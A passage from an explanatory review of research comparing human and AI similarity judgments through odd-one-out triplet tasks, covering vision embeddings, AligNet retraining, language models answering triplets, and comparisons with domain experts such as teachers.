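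The training objective changed scores substantially, even among networks with the same architecture, but the architecture and the number of parameters made almost no difference. Among models that learned from unlabelled images, those trained to tell different images apart scored higher than most of those trained only to treat altered copies of one image alike.

Models also agreed with people more when they were trained on pictures with captions, or on a more varied collection than ImageNet. The amount of data doesn't seem to be the reason, because image–text models trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images all reached similar scores after the researchers adjusted their embeddings as described below.

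Accuracy also varies widely by topic. Muttenthaler and colleagues took the triplets that their VICE model predicted correctly and sorted them by the dimension that mattered most for the answer. The tested models did well on food and animals and poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. Image–text models were among the worst on vehicles, although they did better than most others overall.

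### Transforming an embedding to match people

A model may contain the information people use but weight it differently than people do. To test this, a researcher can multiply each embedding x by a matrix W before calculating similarities. Nosofsky's weights are the special case in which W stretches or shrinks each coordinate separately. A full matrix can also mix coordinates. The researcher chooses W to make people's odd-one-out answers as probable as possible under the softmax, with a penalty on large entries in W.

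The test has to use new objects as well as new triplets. If an embedding has as many coordinates as there are objects, a suitable W can usually move the objects to any positions, so a good fit is not evidence about the model. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore divided the THINGS objects into two sets, one for fitting W and one for testing. With two equal sets, this discards three quarters of random triplets, because they contain objects from both.

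The transformation improved accuracy a great deal. Image–text models and a very large classifier reached 60% to 61.5% on the held-out objects, compared with a ceiling of 67.2%. VICE reaches 64%, but it isn't a vision model and can predict answers only for objects in its training triplets. The same W, fitted only to THINGS, also improved the RSA correlations on both multi-arrangement datasets, so it had captured something about similarity in general, not just about triplet questions.

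The gain was just as clear for SigLIP-So400m, an image–text model, whose accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7% after a transformation (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025). Given the paper's ceiling of 66.7%, the model went from 33% to 85% of the possible improvement over chance.

### Retraining on simulated judgments

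A transformation leaves the model itself unchanged. The *Nature* study went further and retrained whole models, which takes far more similarity judgments than people could supply. It used the transformed SigLIP as a stand-in for people:

1. Fit the transformation of the stand-in model, called the teacher, to the answer probabilities that VICE estimates from the THINGS data. These also convey how uncertain people are, which single choices don't.
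2. Sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's embeddings.
3. Generate 10 million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for each.
4. Train another model, the student, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving its parameters far from their original values.

Muttenthaler and colleagues call the method AligNet. To test it, they collected a new dataset called Levels, with odd-one-out answers from 473 people. Some triplets had images from broadly different categories, some had images from within one category, and some had two images of one class and one of another.

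| Triplets in Levels | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Retraining made the largest difference on broad categories, where the worst model had barely beaten chance. In an example from Muttenthaler and colleagues, one classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background before retraining, and close to other animals afterwards. On class boundaries, the effect depended on how well a model already separated classes. CapPa, a model trained to caption images, gained the most, with its accuracy rising from 70.4% to about 93%. The reported relative gain for the largest classifier is 0.62%, but its printed accuracies, 93.67%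 before retraining and 93.24% after, imply a small loss.

Some retrained models score higher than the human agreement rate in the last column, but that rate isn't the maximum possible score. It measures how often one person matched the majority of the others, whereas the models had to match the majority itself, so a perfect predictor of the majority would score 100%. A model that scores 68.6% matches the group's choices better than a typical member does, but still gets nearly a third of the triplets wrong.

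Retraining also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues correlated how evenly a model's probabilities were spread over the three options with how long people took to answer. On broad categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards.

### What vision models share with people

Models can also be compared with people before any retraining. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, calculated similarities between 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects in each of 162 vision models. They split each model's similarity matrix into 50 non-negative dimensions, as SRF does with human data. To measure how widely models shared a dimension, they matched it with its counterpart in every other model and averaged the overlap, corrected for chance.

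Widely shared dimensions were mostly about meaning. Online workers looked at the images with the highest values on a dimension and judged what the images had in common. They found no pattern 78% of the time for the least shared dimensions, but only 4% of the time for the most shared ones. They described 80% of the most shared dimensions as wholly or partly about a type of object or a concept.

Mahner and colleagues then used each half of a model's dimensions to predict people's odd-one-out answers. The more widely shared half got 42% right and the other half 37%, both above chance (33%) but well below the ceiling. Models with more shared dimensions predicted people's answers better overall (r = 0.76). Neither ImageNet accuracy nor the number of parameters predicted how many shared dimensions a model had.

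Removing a model-specific dimension changed a model's similarity matrix about as much, on average, as removing a shared one. A model's cosine similarities therefore partly reflect structure that other models lack and that helps little in predicting people's answers. This may be one reason a linear transformation helps so much, since it can reduce the weight of those dimensions. The result covers only a particular group of models, though, and Mahner and colleagues note that most were built for tasks people find useful. These models may share more with people than other possible vision systems would.

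### One embedding in several contexts

A fixed embedding gives each triplet a single answer, but people's answers depend on what else they are looking at. Born and colleagues tested how much this reduces the embedding's agreement with people. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Each response becomes six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones. The rejected image counts as the odd one out, and the central image is the context.

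In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the context is a deer. Given the deer, the canoe is the odd one out because the other two pictures contain animals. A model that ignores the deer groups the canoe with the cart as vehicles and picks the dog.

Born and colleagues compared three versions of each model: the original embedding, the embedding after a single transformation fitted to these answers, and a version in which the central image also changes the weights. For DINOv2, a self-supervised model that had been retrained with AligNet, the three versions scored 57.7%, 59.8% and 68.7%. Letting the central image change the weights added about nine percentage points for all three retrained models. The 15% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 59.8% to 68.7%.

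A fixed embedding therefore performs much worse when the context varies from question to question, even if it has been fitted to people's answers. But the size of the loss partly reflects how the triplets were built. People compared images with a central one rather than choosing an odd one out, so a model that isn't given the central image lacks the information that decided the answer. Born and colleagues compared their method only with versions that ignored the central image. A simpler rule, picking the image least similar to the central one in the fixed embedding, would also use the context and might close part of the gap. The experiment supports letting similarity depend on context, but it doesn't establish that the embedding itself has to change.

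### Words

For words, Linhardt and colleagues used an existing dataset of anchored questions, each answered by at least 17 people. After removing ties, they had 2,539 triplets. They compared the majority's choice on each triplet with embeddings from inside 32 language models, ranging from 270 million to about 9 billion parameters.

At their best layers, most models matched the majority choice on 77% to 82% of triplets. An average person matched it 82% of the time, and a set of ratings of how words relate to the senses and to action matched it 74% of the time. Unlike the vision models, these models seem close to an average person without any transformation. But an average person's score isn't the highest possible, and some triplets are very easy, such as deciding whether "waterwheel" is closer to "watermill" or "fingerlike".

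Model size had no consistent effect on scores. The best-scoring model without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) had only 450 million parameters. Instruction tuning greatly improved some model families, raising Minitron-4B's score from 59% to 78%, for example, but barely changed others. Differences of a point or two between models are within the margin of error.

Most people said "cat" was closer to "meow" than to "rat", but all the models without instruction tuning placed it closer to "rat". In other examples too, people matched words by association and the models by type, though Linhardt and colleagues caution that a handful of examples can't establish this pattern. The question was which word was closer in meaning, and it didn't specify whether association counts, so a more specific question might remove some of these disagreements.

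Embeddings predicted people's choices better than they predicted how strongly people agreed. The researchers measured how clearly a model preferred one option by the ratio of the two options' distances to the anchor, then correlated this with how strongly people agreed. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model, so a small difference between two cosine similarities is a poor sign that people would disagree.

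### Which of two pairs is more alike

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked people which of two pairs of items was more similar, a question that triplets leave out. The items were words, pictures or a mixture. Each of 115 volunteers answered 25 of these questions, and the 2,875 answers covered 872 different comparisons. The researchers then checked, for 12 embedding models, whether people chose the pair with the higher cosine similarity. The models included OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Google's gemini-embedding-001 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

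Text models, which the researchers tested only on words, matched people on 57% to 69% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, and text-embedding-3-large scored highest. Models that embed both text and images averaged 52% to 57%. They did best when all the items were pictures (59% to 64%), and some fell below 50% when all were words.

Li and colleagues read this as evidence that embeddings match human judgment only partly, but when exactly two people answered the same comparison, they agreed only 52.8% of the time. By the formula for two answers per question, no predictor could match more than about 62% of individual answers to such comparisons. One likely cause of the low agreement is that the researchers paired the words at random. Most pairs were therefore unrelated, and there is often no good answer to which of two unrelated pairs is more alike.

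This affects the mixed comparisons most. They had about 1.4 answers each, so a model's score depended mainly on matching one or two people. The models scored 51.5% to 56.1%, which could be close to the best possible. The word comparisons had about nine answers each, which makes the majority more trustworthy, but there were only 100 of them, so the 95% interval around the best model's 69% runs from about 60% to 78%. That overlaps with the intervals of most of the other text models. The ranking of commercial embedding models is therefore still unclear, and a larger study with related pairs and repeated questions could settle it.

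### Whether a higher score makes a model more useful

Several results suggest that triplet accuracy is a poor guide to a model's other abilities. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 study, it was nearly unrelated to ImageNet accuracy, and among image–text models the relationship was negative. In standard classifiers, the layer that agreed best with people was not the best one for new classification tasks. In Linhardt and colleagues' study, a language model with 450 million parameters had one of the highest scores, although models from its family almost never followed the required answer format when prompted with the same questions.

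The best opposing evidence comes from training models to be more like people. After AligNet retraining, the student models did better in 32 of 40 tests of classifying images from one labelled example per class. DINOv2's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, rose by up to 9.5 points. The student models also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as other kinds of animal within the same class.

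These findings are compatible because an embedding can score highly for many reasons, and only some of them help with other tasks. Placing lizards near other animals helps a model learn "animal" from a single picture of a lizard. It doesn't help the model tell two species of lizard apart, and matching people on broad categories can make that harder. THINGS has one photograph per object, so a transformation fitted to it gets no information about differences between photographs of the same kind of thing, and it may shrink the directions that encode those differences.

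An earlier paper by the same group, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), had already encountered this problem. It began with a transformation that only maximised agreement with people. According to the *Nature* study, that kind of transformation agreed with people slightly better than one that also preserved each image's nearest neighbours, but it did worse on other tasks. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the version that preserved this local structure improved both agreement with people and performance on several vision tasks. AligNet's penalties on changing the teacher's embedding and the student's parameters serve the same purpose, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found hardly any trade-off with them.

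It is less certain how much of AligNet's benefit comes from human judgments. The students learned from a strong image–text model, and copying such a teacher could improve a weaker model even without any human answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a retrained model with a baseline that lacked the human alignment. On triplets where the two gave different answers, every participant in a new experiment chose the aligned model's answer more often, so the human answers clearly matter for agreement with people. Measuring how much they contribute to the other gains would require the same comparison on the classification tasks, with a student that copies the teacher before its transformation.

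## Having a language model answer the questions

The other way to test a language model is to ask it the triplet questions in words, collect its answers and recover an embedding from them, as with human judges. This works even for models whose internals are private, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a layer. Studdiford and colleagues used this method with their 77 models because no general method identifies which part of a network holds its knowledge of meaning. Asking in words also let them give people and models much the same test.

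The resulting map can differ from the geometry inside the model. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings the same way every time, but when a model reads a question, each word affects how it processes the others, so it can compare the same two items on different features in different questions. The model also has to turn the comparison into a reply, and it can fail at that step even if its embeddings group the items sensibly. A model that writes out its reasoning first can draw on knowledge that no single layer's cosine similarities reflect.

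### From the prompt to the map

In *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, McKnight and Fyshe (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 triplets from THINGS as lists of three words. They asked it which objects were more similar to each other and told it to name the one that didn't match, in a fixed format so that a program could find the chosen word in the reply. Each question should go into a separate conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

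GPT-3.5 strongly preferred some positions in the list, whereas people's choices on the same task were spread about evenly over the three positions. McKnight and Fyshe therefore put each triplet to the model in all six possible orders and kept the most common answer. They report 4,385,040 answers for $722, or about 0.016 cents each, compared with about a cent for each THINGS worker's answer. (That total is three answers per triplet for their 1.46 million triplets, not six, so either the count or the description of the procedure is wrong.)

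An anchored question can list its two options in only two orders. Suppose a model picks the first option 30% of the time regardless of what it is, and otherwise answers without bias. If a mug is always listed first and the unbiased answer is 50/50, the model picks the mug 65% of the time, and the fitted map puts the mug too close to the anchor. Randomising the order turns the preference into noise, so an option that the unbiased model would pick 90% of the time gets 78% of the answers. Asking in both orders balances the preference exactly, and how often the answer changes with the order shows how large the preference is. Studdiford and colleagues drew their triplets at random but don't describe asking them in both orders. A position preference would probably have lowered a model's score in their study.

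A single reply is one random draw from the model's possible answers. A researcher can sample many replies, but 20 replies to an evenly split question still leave a standard error of 11 percentage points. If the model's software reveals how probable each next piece of text is, the researcher can read off the probability of each option directly. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, did this with models that compared the quality of texts, and averaged over the two orders to remove position bias. If the mug has a probability of 0.9 when listed first and 0.4 when listed second, its corrected probability is 0.65. The logistic triplet model can use such a value p directly by charging

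−p·ln P − (1 − p)·ln(1 − P),

where P is the probability that the map predicts. The answer then counts 65% towards one option and 35% towards the other.

Probabilities don't always give better results than plain choices. Qian and colleagues ranked summaries with eight small open-weight models and compared the rankings with human scores. For six of the eight, the ranking fitted to plain choices was closer to the human one. When they combined all eight models, probabilities did better, with a rank correlation of 0.49 with the human ranking, compared with 0.47 for plain choices. They argue that a single model's probabilities often contradict one another, and that keeping only which summary the model preferred removes some of that noise.

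They also gave each model its own scale σ, which divides the differences between scores and is fitted along with them. Models with more circular answers got a larger σ and so had less influence. This weighting raised the correlation to 0.505. A triplet study that pools several language models could divide the differences in squared distance the same way, but no such weighting can detect a bias that most of the models share.

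Some replies name neither option or ignore the required format. Linhardt and colleagues found that 0% to 7% of replies were invalid for most of their instruction-tuned models, but nearly 100% were invalid for the OpenELM family. A few invalid replies can be dropped, unless they cluster on particular items and would leave those items with too few answers. Replacing them with random guesses would make the two options look equally similar to the anchor.

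The fitting and the checks on held-out triplets and circular answers then work as they do for human answers. Repeated answers from one model show only how consistent that model is, not how much people would disagree.

A further check is to reword the prompt, fit a second map and compare the two by Procrustes alignment. The difference should be about as small as that between two runs with the same wording. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, show how much the prompt can matter. They gave 453,642 odd-one-out questions from THINGS to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, and compared its answers with people's:

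| Model size (parameters) | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% |

Of the models tested, the largest agreed with people least when it answered immediately and most when it reasoned step by step. Using only one of the prompts could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the effect of model size.

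### What predicted agreement in 77 models

Studdiford and colleagues' models ranged from about 100 million to 42 billion parameters. The researchers used the crowd kernel method to fit a 30-dimensional map to each model's 35,000 answers about the 128 objects. They then aligned it with the human map from THINGS and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distances left after alignment) / (squared spread of the human map).

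An R² of 1 means the maps match perfectly. The highest score was 0.49, for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the lowest was 0.03, for GPT-J, a model from 2021. The low scores are little evidence that the maps are similar, because rotating one map to fit the other would give an R² of about 0.16 even for two unrelated maps of 128 items, each spread evenly over 30 dimensions. The human map is spread less evenly, so its baseline is probably lower.

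The researchers looked at each property of the models separately, then fitted a regression with all the properties together:

| Property | On its own | With the other properties held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher R² | Higher R² (strongest predictor) |
| Size of the internal embedding | r = 0.54 | Higher R² |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | r = 0.40 | Higher R² |
| Longest text the model accepts | r = 0.35 | Higher R² |
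| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | Lower R² |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | No significant effect |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | No significant effect |
| Training on images | No significant effect | Lower R² |

Instruction tuning raised R² by 0.13 with the other properties held constant. Large models scored higher, but properties that tend to come with size, such as wider layers, explained this in the regression. The result for images comes from only a few models. Vocabulary size and the choice of activation function (the formula that determines each unit's output) made no significant difference even on their own. The main findings also held for a second set of 213 emotion words.

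Because the study is correlational, it can't show why instruction tuning helps. Tuning may change how a model represents objects, or it may mostly teach the model to answer questions. For OLMo 2 7B, an open model released at several stages of training, R² was 0.18 before instruction tuning and 0.35 after the first stage, in which a model learns from example replies. It rose only to 0.36 after training on preferences between replies, then fell to 0.24 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In the 13-billion-parameter version, most of the gain also came in the first stage, but the last stage didn't lower R². These patterns fit the second explanation better, though they don't rule out the first.

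The study's comparison of object categories is less convincing. Studdiford and colleagues aligned the maps separately within each category and found that models agreed with people more about furniture and containers than about animals and food. But the set has 10 pieces of furniture and 7 containers, compared with 20 animals and 31 foods. Rotation improves the match most when a map has few points, so the small categories had an advantage.

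Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks tended to agree more with people, as measured by R². The correlation with R² was 0.74 for BigBenchHard (difficult reasoning tasks), 0.71 for MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), 0.68 for IFEval (following instructions), 0.56 for GPQA (graduate-level science) and 0.36 for MuSR (reasoning about long stories). BigBenchHard scores therefore explain 55% of the variation in R², and MuSR scores explain 13%. Instruction tuning probably accounts for part of the correlations, since it helps with both the benchmarks and the triplet question.

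The relationship also failed to hold among the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BigBenchHard, but several much weaker open-weight models had a higher R². FastText, a much smaller and older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, also had a notably high R². R² on this task is therefore a poor measure of how capable a strong model is.

### What models answer and what they represent

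Linhardt and colleagues tested both routes on the same word triplets. Besides comparing embeddings, they asked the 15 instruction-tuned models the question in words. The table shows how often each method matched the majority of people:

| Instruction-tuned model | From embeddings (best layer) | From answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 79% | 70% |
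| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |

The embeddings did about equally well at every size, but the answers caught up only at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Invalid replies can't explain the gap, because they were at most 7% of these models' replies. The smallest Qwen model's 44% is significantly below chance, so something other than meaning, such as the order of the options, probably decided many of its answers.

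The small models therefore contain information about similarity that they don't use when answering. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that a model's embedding score may be an approximate upper limit on the accuracy of its answers. The limit can't be strict, because Gemma 2 9B's answers were right 83% of the time and its embeddings 82%, even though choosing the best layer on the test triplets raises the embedding scores. The study included no model above 9 billion parameters, and larger models may well answer more accurately than any comparison of their embeddings, especially if they reason first.

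Three pairs of models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to compare the effect of instruction tuning on embeddings and on answers:

| Model | Triplet accuracy from embeddings, before → after tuning | R² of the map from answers, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% → 79% | 0.13 → 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% → 82% | 0.18 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 79% | 0.10 → 0.46 |

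The measures and words differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. The two Gemma models already had embeddings close to human judgments before tuning, while the maps built from their answers were barely better than unrelated maps. Their low R² before tuning therefore reflects their ability to answer more than how they represent objects. In Qwen, tuning seems to have changed both the ability to answer and the representation.

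### Whether the structure survives a change of task

If a judge has a stable sense of how similar things are, different tasks should reveal roughly the same map. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. They derived one map from features that people had listed for each item, another from anchored questions and a third from similarity ratings. The features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and the anchored answers and ratings came from online workers in the United States.

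The maps from people's answers to the three tasks agreed well. The squared Procrustes correlation, which measures how much of the variation in one map the other explains, was 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings. The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model a few years earlier. Its triplet answers explained 80% of the variation in people's triplet map, but its ratings explained only 14% of that variation. The ratings also explained less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own maps from the other two tasks. Suresh and colleagues concluded that the model may lack a stable conceptual core and that its apparent structure depends on how the question is asked.

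The contrast is weaker than the title suggests. GPT-3's feature and triplet maps explained 72% of each other's variation, as much as people's triplets and ratings did, so most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from its ratings. The items also fall into two obvious groups, animals and tools. People's triplet and rating maps mainly separated these groups and showed little structure within them, and that shared division is enough to produce high correlations. The human maps might have agreed less if the items had been 30 kinds of tool.

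It is unclear whether the finding still holds for the strongest current models. Some recent models are still sensitive to wording. E and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model matched people on 37% or 55% of the same triplets, depending on the prompt. But that study changed the prompt within one task. Testing the original claim would require giving a current model and a group of people all three tasks on a larger set of items, then comparing how well the model's maps agree across tasks with how well the people's do. Suresh and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning brought models' maps closer to people's but made only some models more consistent across tasks, so the test should include step-by-step reasoning.

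### Naming the dimensions in a model's answers

A researcher can also fit non-negative dimensions to a model's odd-one-out answers and name them, as with the human THINGS data. McKnight and Fyshe fitted SPoSE to GPT-3.5's answers and found 39 dimensions of noticeable size. Six members of the research team looked at pictures of the objects along each dimension and gave them names such as "animal-related", "furniture-related" and "medical". Over half of the dimensions correlated above 0.5 with a similarly named human dimension. The model's answers captured colours poorly, perhaps because it received only words while people saw photographs.

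McKnight and Fyshe found that similarities from 1.46 million GPT-3.5 answers had a correlation of 0.44 with similarities from a separate set of human answers. Similarities from about 180,000 human answers, an eighth as many, had a correlation of 0.85 with that same set. Adding GPT-3.5 answers to a smaller set of human answers made the fit worse for every size they tested. Replacing a quarter of the human answers with GPT-3.5 answers lowered the score by less than 10%, so a few crowd workers who secretly use a language model wouldn't ruin a dataset. These results are specific to GPT-3.5, and a stronger model with access to the photographs might do better.

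In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues worked on a larger scale, collecting millions of answers from language models and from multimodal models, which also accept images. They recovered 66 interpretable dimensions. SPoSE's map of the human answers also has 66, but the number depends on the stopping rule, so the match is weak evidence of a shared structure. Interpretable dimensions aren't enough either, as the GPT-3.5 results show, because almost any judge who knows what the objects are will produce dimensions for food, animals and vehicles. A stronger test is how well the model's answers predict people's choices on held-out triplets, compared with the reliability ceiling.

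### Training a model on human dimensions

E and colleagues used the 66 human dimensions to train multimodal models to learn both the human choice for each triplet and the reason for it. To find which dimension mattered most for each triplet, they first removed one dimension at a time from the SPoSE lists and recorded how much the predicted probability of the human choice changed.

In the earlier example of tomato, milk and lipstick, the model with all three dimensions predicts that 63% of judges keep tomato and milk together. Removing "food or drink" lowers the share to 19%, while removing "red" raises it to 74% and removing "comes in a container" raises it to 66%. "Food or drink" changes the share most, so it counts as the reason for the choice.

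A language model then wrote a short explanation of each choice based on that dimension. E and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL to produce the explanation followed by the answer. The training data included about 80,000 triplets, plus about 228,000 examples from general image tasks to keep the model from losing its other abilities.

After training, the three sizes of the model matched people on 56.2% to 57.0% of held-out triplets. The gain over the untrained models' step-by-step answers was 3.4 points for the smallest model, 4.7 for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest. All three remain well below the 68.7% ceiling. They are also below the 61.7% that Muttenthaler and colleagues reached with a linear transformation of an image–text model's embeddings, even though that test used new objects and this one held out only triplets. Scores rose by 3 to 4 points on MMMU, a test of college-level questions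 with images, but fell by up to 3.6 points on MMBench, a broader test of image understanding.

The main comparisons are with untrained models, so they don't show whether the explanations helped more than training on the answers alone. Telling the smallest untrained model only the name of the dimension that mattered lowered its accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%. The explanations also reduce each choice to a single dimension. E and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how dimensions combine, and that the explanations sometimes contain factual errors.

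### Grouping medical studies by similarity

Panagiotopoulou and colleagues used a language model's triplet answers to look for groups of similar studies before doing a meta-analysis. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, which is hard to interpret if the studies' true effects differ widely. The 58 studies in their data compared the IQ of children born very preterm with that of children born at term, measured between the ages of 4 and 7.

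Their procedure had four steps:

1. Give a model from the GPT-5.4 family the characteristics of three studies, ask which of two is more similar to the third, and request a short explanation.
2. Keep 1,160 of the answers and fit a two-dimensional map with soft ordinal embedding.
3. Divide the map into three clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
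4. Run a separate meta-analysis in each cluster.

The between-study variance, τ², measures how much the true effects differ. It was 0.11 across all 58 studies. One cluster of 15 studies had a τ² of only 0.06 and a larger average IQ difference than the rest. The other two clusters had τ² values of 0.15 and 0.11. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.24 in the 15-study cluster and 0.33 overall.

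The researchers present the first cluster as a more homogeneous group that the overall analysis had hidden. The cluster reappeared with other random subsets of the answers, and it stayed nearly the same when they divided the map into four or five clusters. So it is a stable feature of the model's answers, but its stability doesn't show that its low variance is real.

A random group of 15 studies will sometimes have a low variance too. If each study's sampling error has a variance of 0.03 and the effects follow a bell curve, a rough calculation gives a random group of 15 about a one in eight chance of an estimated τ² of 0.06 or less. With three random groups, the chance that at least one is that low is about one in five. To test whether the low variance is due to chance, the researcher could run a permutation test, randomly dividing the 58 studies into groups of the same sizes a few thousand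 times and counting how often the lowest τ² is 0.06 or less. The same test on the average effect would show whether the first cluster's larger IQ difference is also unusual.

Together, the clusters also explain little of the variance between studies (τ²). Their average τ², weighted by the number of studies, is between 0.10 and 0.13, depending on how the other 43 studies divide between the second and third clusters. This is about the same as the 0.11 for all studies. An ordinary regression on the most important study characteristics had already reduced τ² to 0.08.

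There is limited evidence that the model's answers are accurate. The map violated fewer than 10% of the answers it was fitted to, but the researchers report no accuracy on held-out triplets. They judged a sample of the model's explanations reasonable, but a language model can often write a reasonable explanation for either option because two studies usually have something in common. No clinician or statistician answered the triplets independently. If two experts answered the same hundred questions, their answers would show how often the model agrees with experts and how often the experts agree with each other.

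## Comparing models with domain experts

Most of the human answers so far came from lay people judging everyday things. A dermatologist comparing wounds, or a teacher comparing notes on a lesson, notices features that lay people miss. Experts are also more expensive. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) paid teachers $50 an hour, or two to four dollars per odd-one-out answer, compared with about a cent for a THINGS worker. Expert studies therefore have hundreds of answers rather than the millions in crowd studies, and often only one answer per question.

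Experts also disagree with one another for good reasons, since people who know a subject equally well may use it for different purposes.

### Fishermen, landscapers and taxonomists

In 1989, Boster and Johnson compared how commercial fishermen and novices group ocean fish. They used free sorting, in which people put the fish into piles, instead of triplet questions. *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, by Medin, Ross and colleagues, reports that the fishermen's piles matched scientific classification less well than the novices' did. The fishermen may have grouped fish by what they do with them.

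Studies of other experts fit this explanation. Landscapers tend to sort trees by their uses, while park maintenance workers and taxonomists sort them more in line with scientific classification. Expert bird watchers, whose aim is to identify birds, match scientific classification better than novices do. But even experts with similar goals can differ. Medin and colleagues compared Menominee Indian and European American anglers in Wisconsin. Both groups fished the same area with the same methods and had several decades of experience on average. The European Americans tended to sort fish by goals and the Menominee by ecology. Further experiments suggested that the two groups had much the same knowledge but organised it differently.

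A model that has learned biology from textbooks could therefore agree with taxonomists and disagree with fishermen without being wrong. A score for agreement with experts is meaningful only if the researcher says who the experts were and for what purpose they judged similarity.

Pile sorts are a quick way to collect some of an expert's triplet judgments. If two fish are in one pile and a third is in another, the third is the odd one out. If all three are in the same pile, or in three different piles, the odd one out is undetermined. Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, recommends a successive pile sort, which continues until the items form a complete tree of two-way splits. The tree determines the odd one out in every triplet, because some split always separates one item from the other two. For 15 specimens, 14 splits determine all 455 triplets. But a tree can't contain contradictions,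 so it doesn't show which judgments the expert was unsure about.

### Odd-one-out questions for teachers

Nam and colleagues tested whether language models and experts express the same ideas in free text. In the first of two sets of texts, 11 mathematics teachers used transcripts of four middle school lessons to write notes on what students had understood. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote two notes per lesson. In the second set, 32 English teachers and four language models gave feedback on 18 student essays.

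Other experts then saw three notes on the same lesson or essay and picked the most different one. Ten mathematics educators gave 640 answers, and seven English teachers gave 458. They also rated each triplet as easy, moderate or difficult.

The researchers developed the similarity criterion with two mathematics experts and four writing experts, who tried it on a few sample tasks. For essays, the judges had to compare the changes requested in the feedback and ignore its tone, length and style. For lessons, they had to compare the underlying ideas.

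Wording can change which item people pick as the odd one out. Boster notes that most American English speakers pick "father" from "grandfather", "father" and "grandson", but "my grandson" from "my grandfather", "my father" and "my grandson". Adding "my" shifts attention from the family relationships to the people, two of whom are older adults.

The researchers compared the experts' answers with 36 automatic measures of four kinds:

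- BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share.
- Cosine similarity between embeddings from 16 models, with and without further processing.
- Topic models, which describe each text by the share of it that belongs to each topic.
- Language models that answered the odd-one-out question themselves, five times per triplet.

For each triplet, the experts' answers give the share who picked each note. The researchers compared these shares with a measure's predicted probabilities by calculating the Hellinger distance. If the experts' shares are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the predictions are q₁, q₂ and q₃, it is

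H = √(1 − √(p₁q₁) − √(p₂q₂) − √(p₃q₃)).

The Hellinger distance is 0 if the two sets of numbers are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The researchers preferred it to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the prediction gives zero probability to an answer that any expert chose. Suppose 95% of experts pick the first note and 5% the second. A prediction that gives the first note a probability of 1 has a Hellinger distance of 0.16, while one that gives each note a probability of one third has a distance of 0.56.

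| Method | Mathematics notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each note | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings from GPT-2 XL | 0.653 | 0.481 |
| Embeddings from OpenAI's ada | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 answering the question | 0.541 | 0.374 |

GPT-4.1 came closest to the experts on both sets, while the embeddings barely differed from a uniform guess on mathematics. Nam and colleagues report an advantage of 11% to 18% for language model judges. They conclude that these judges can reduce experts' workload but can't replace the experts.

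### One answer per mathematics question

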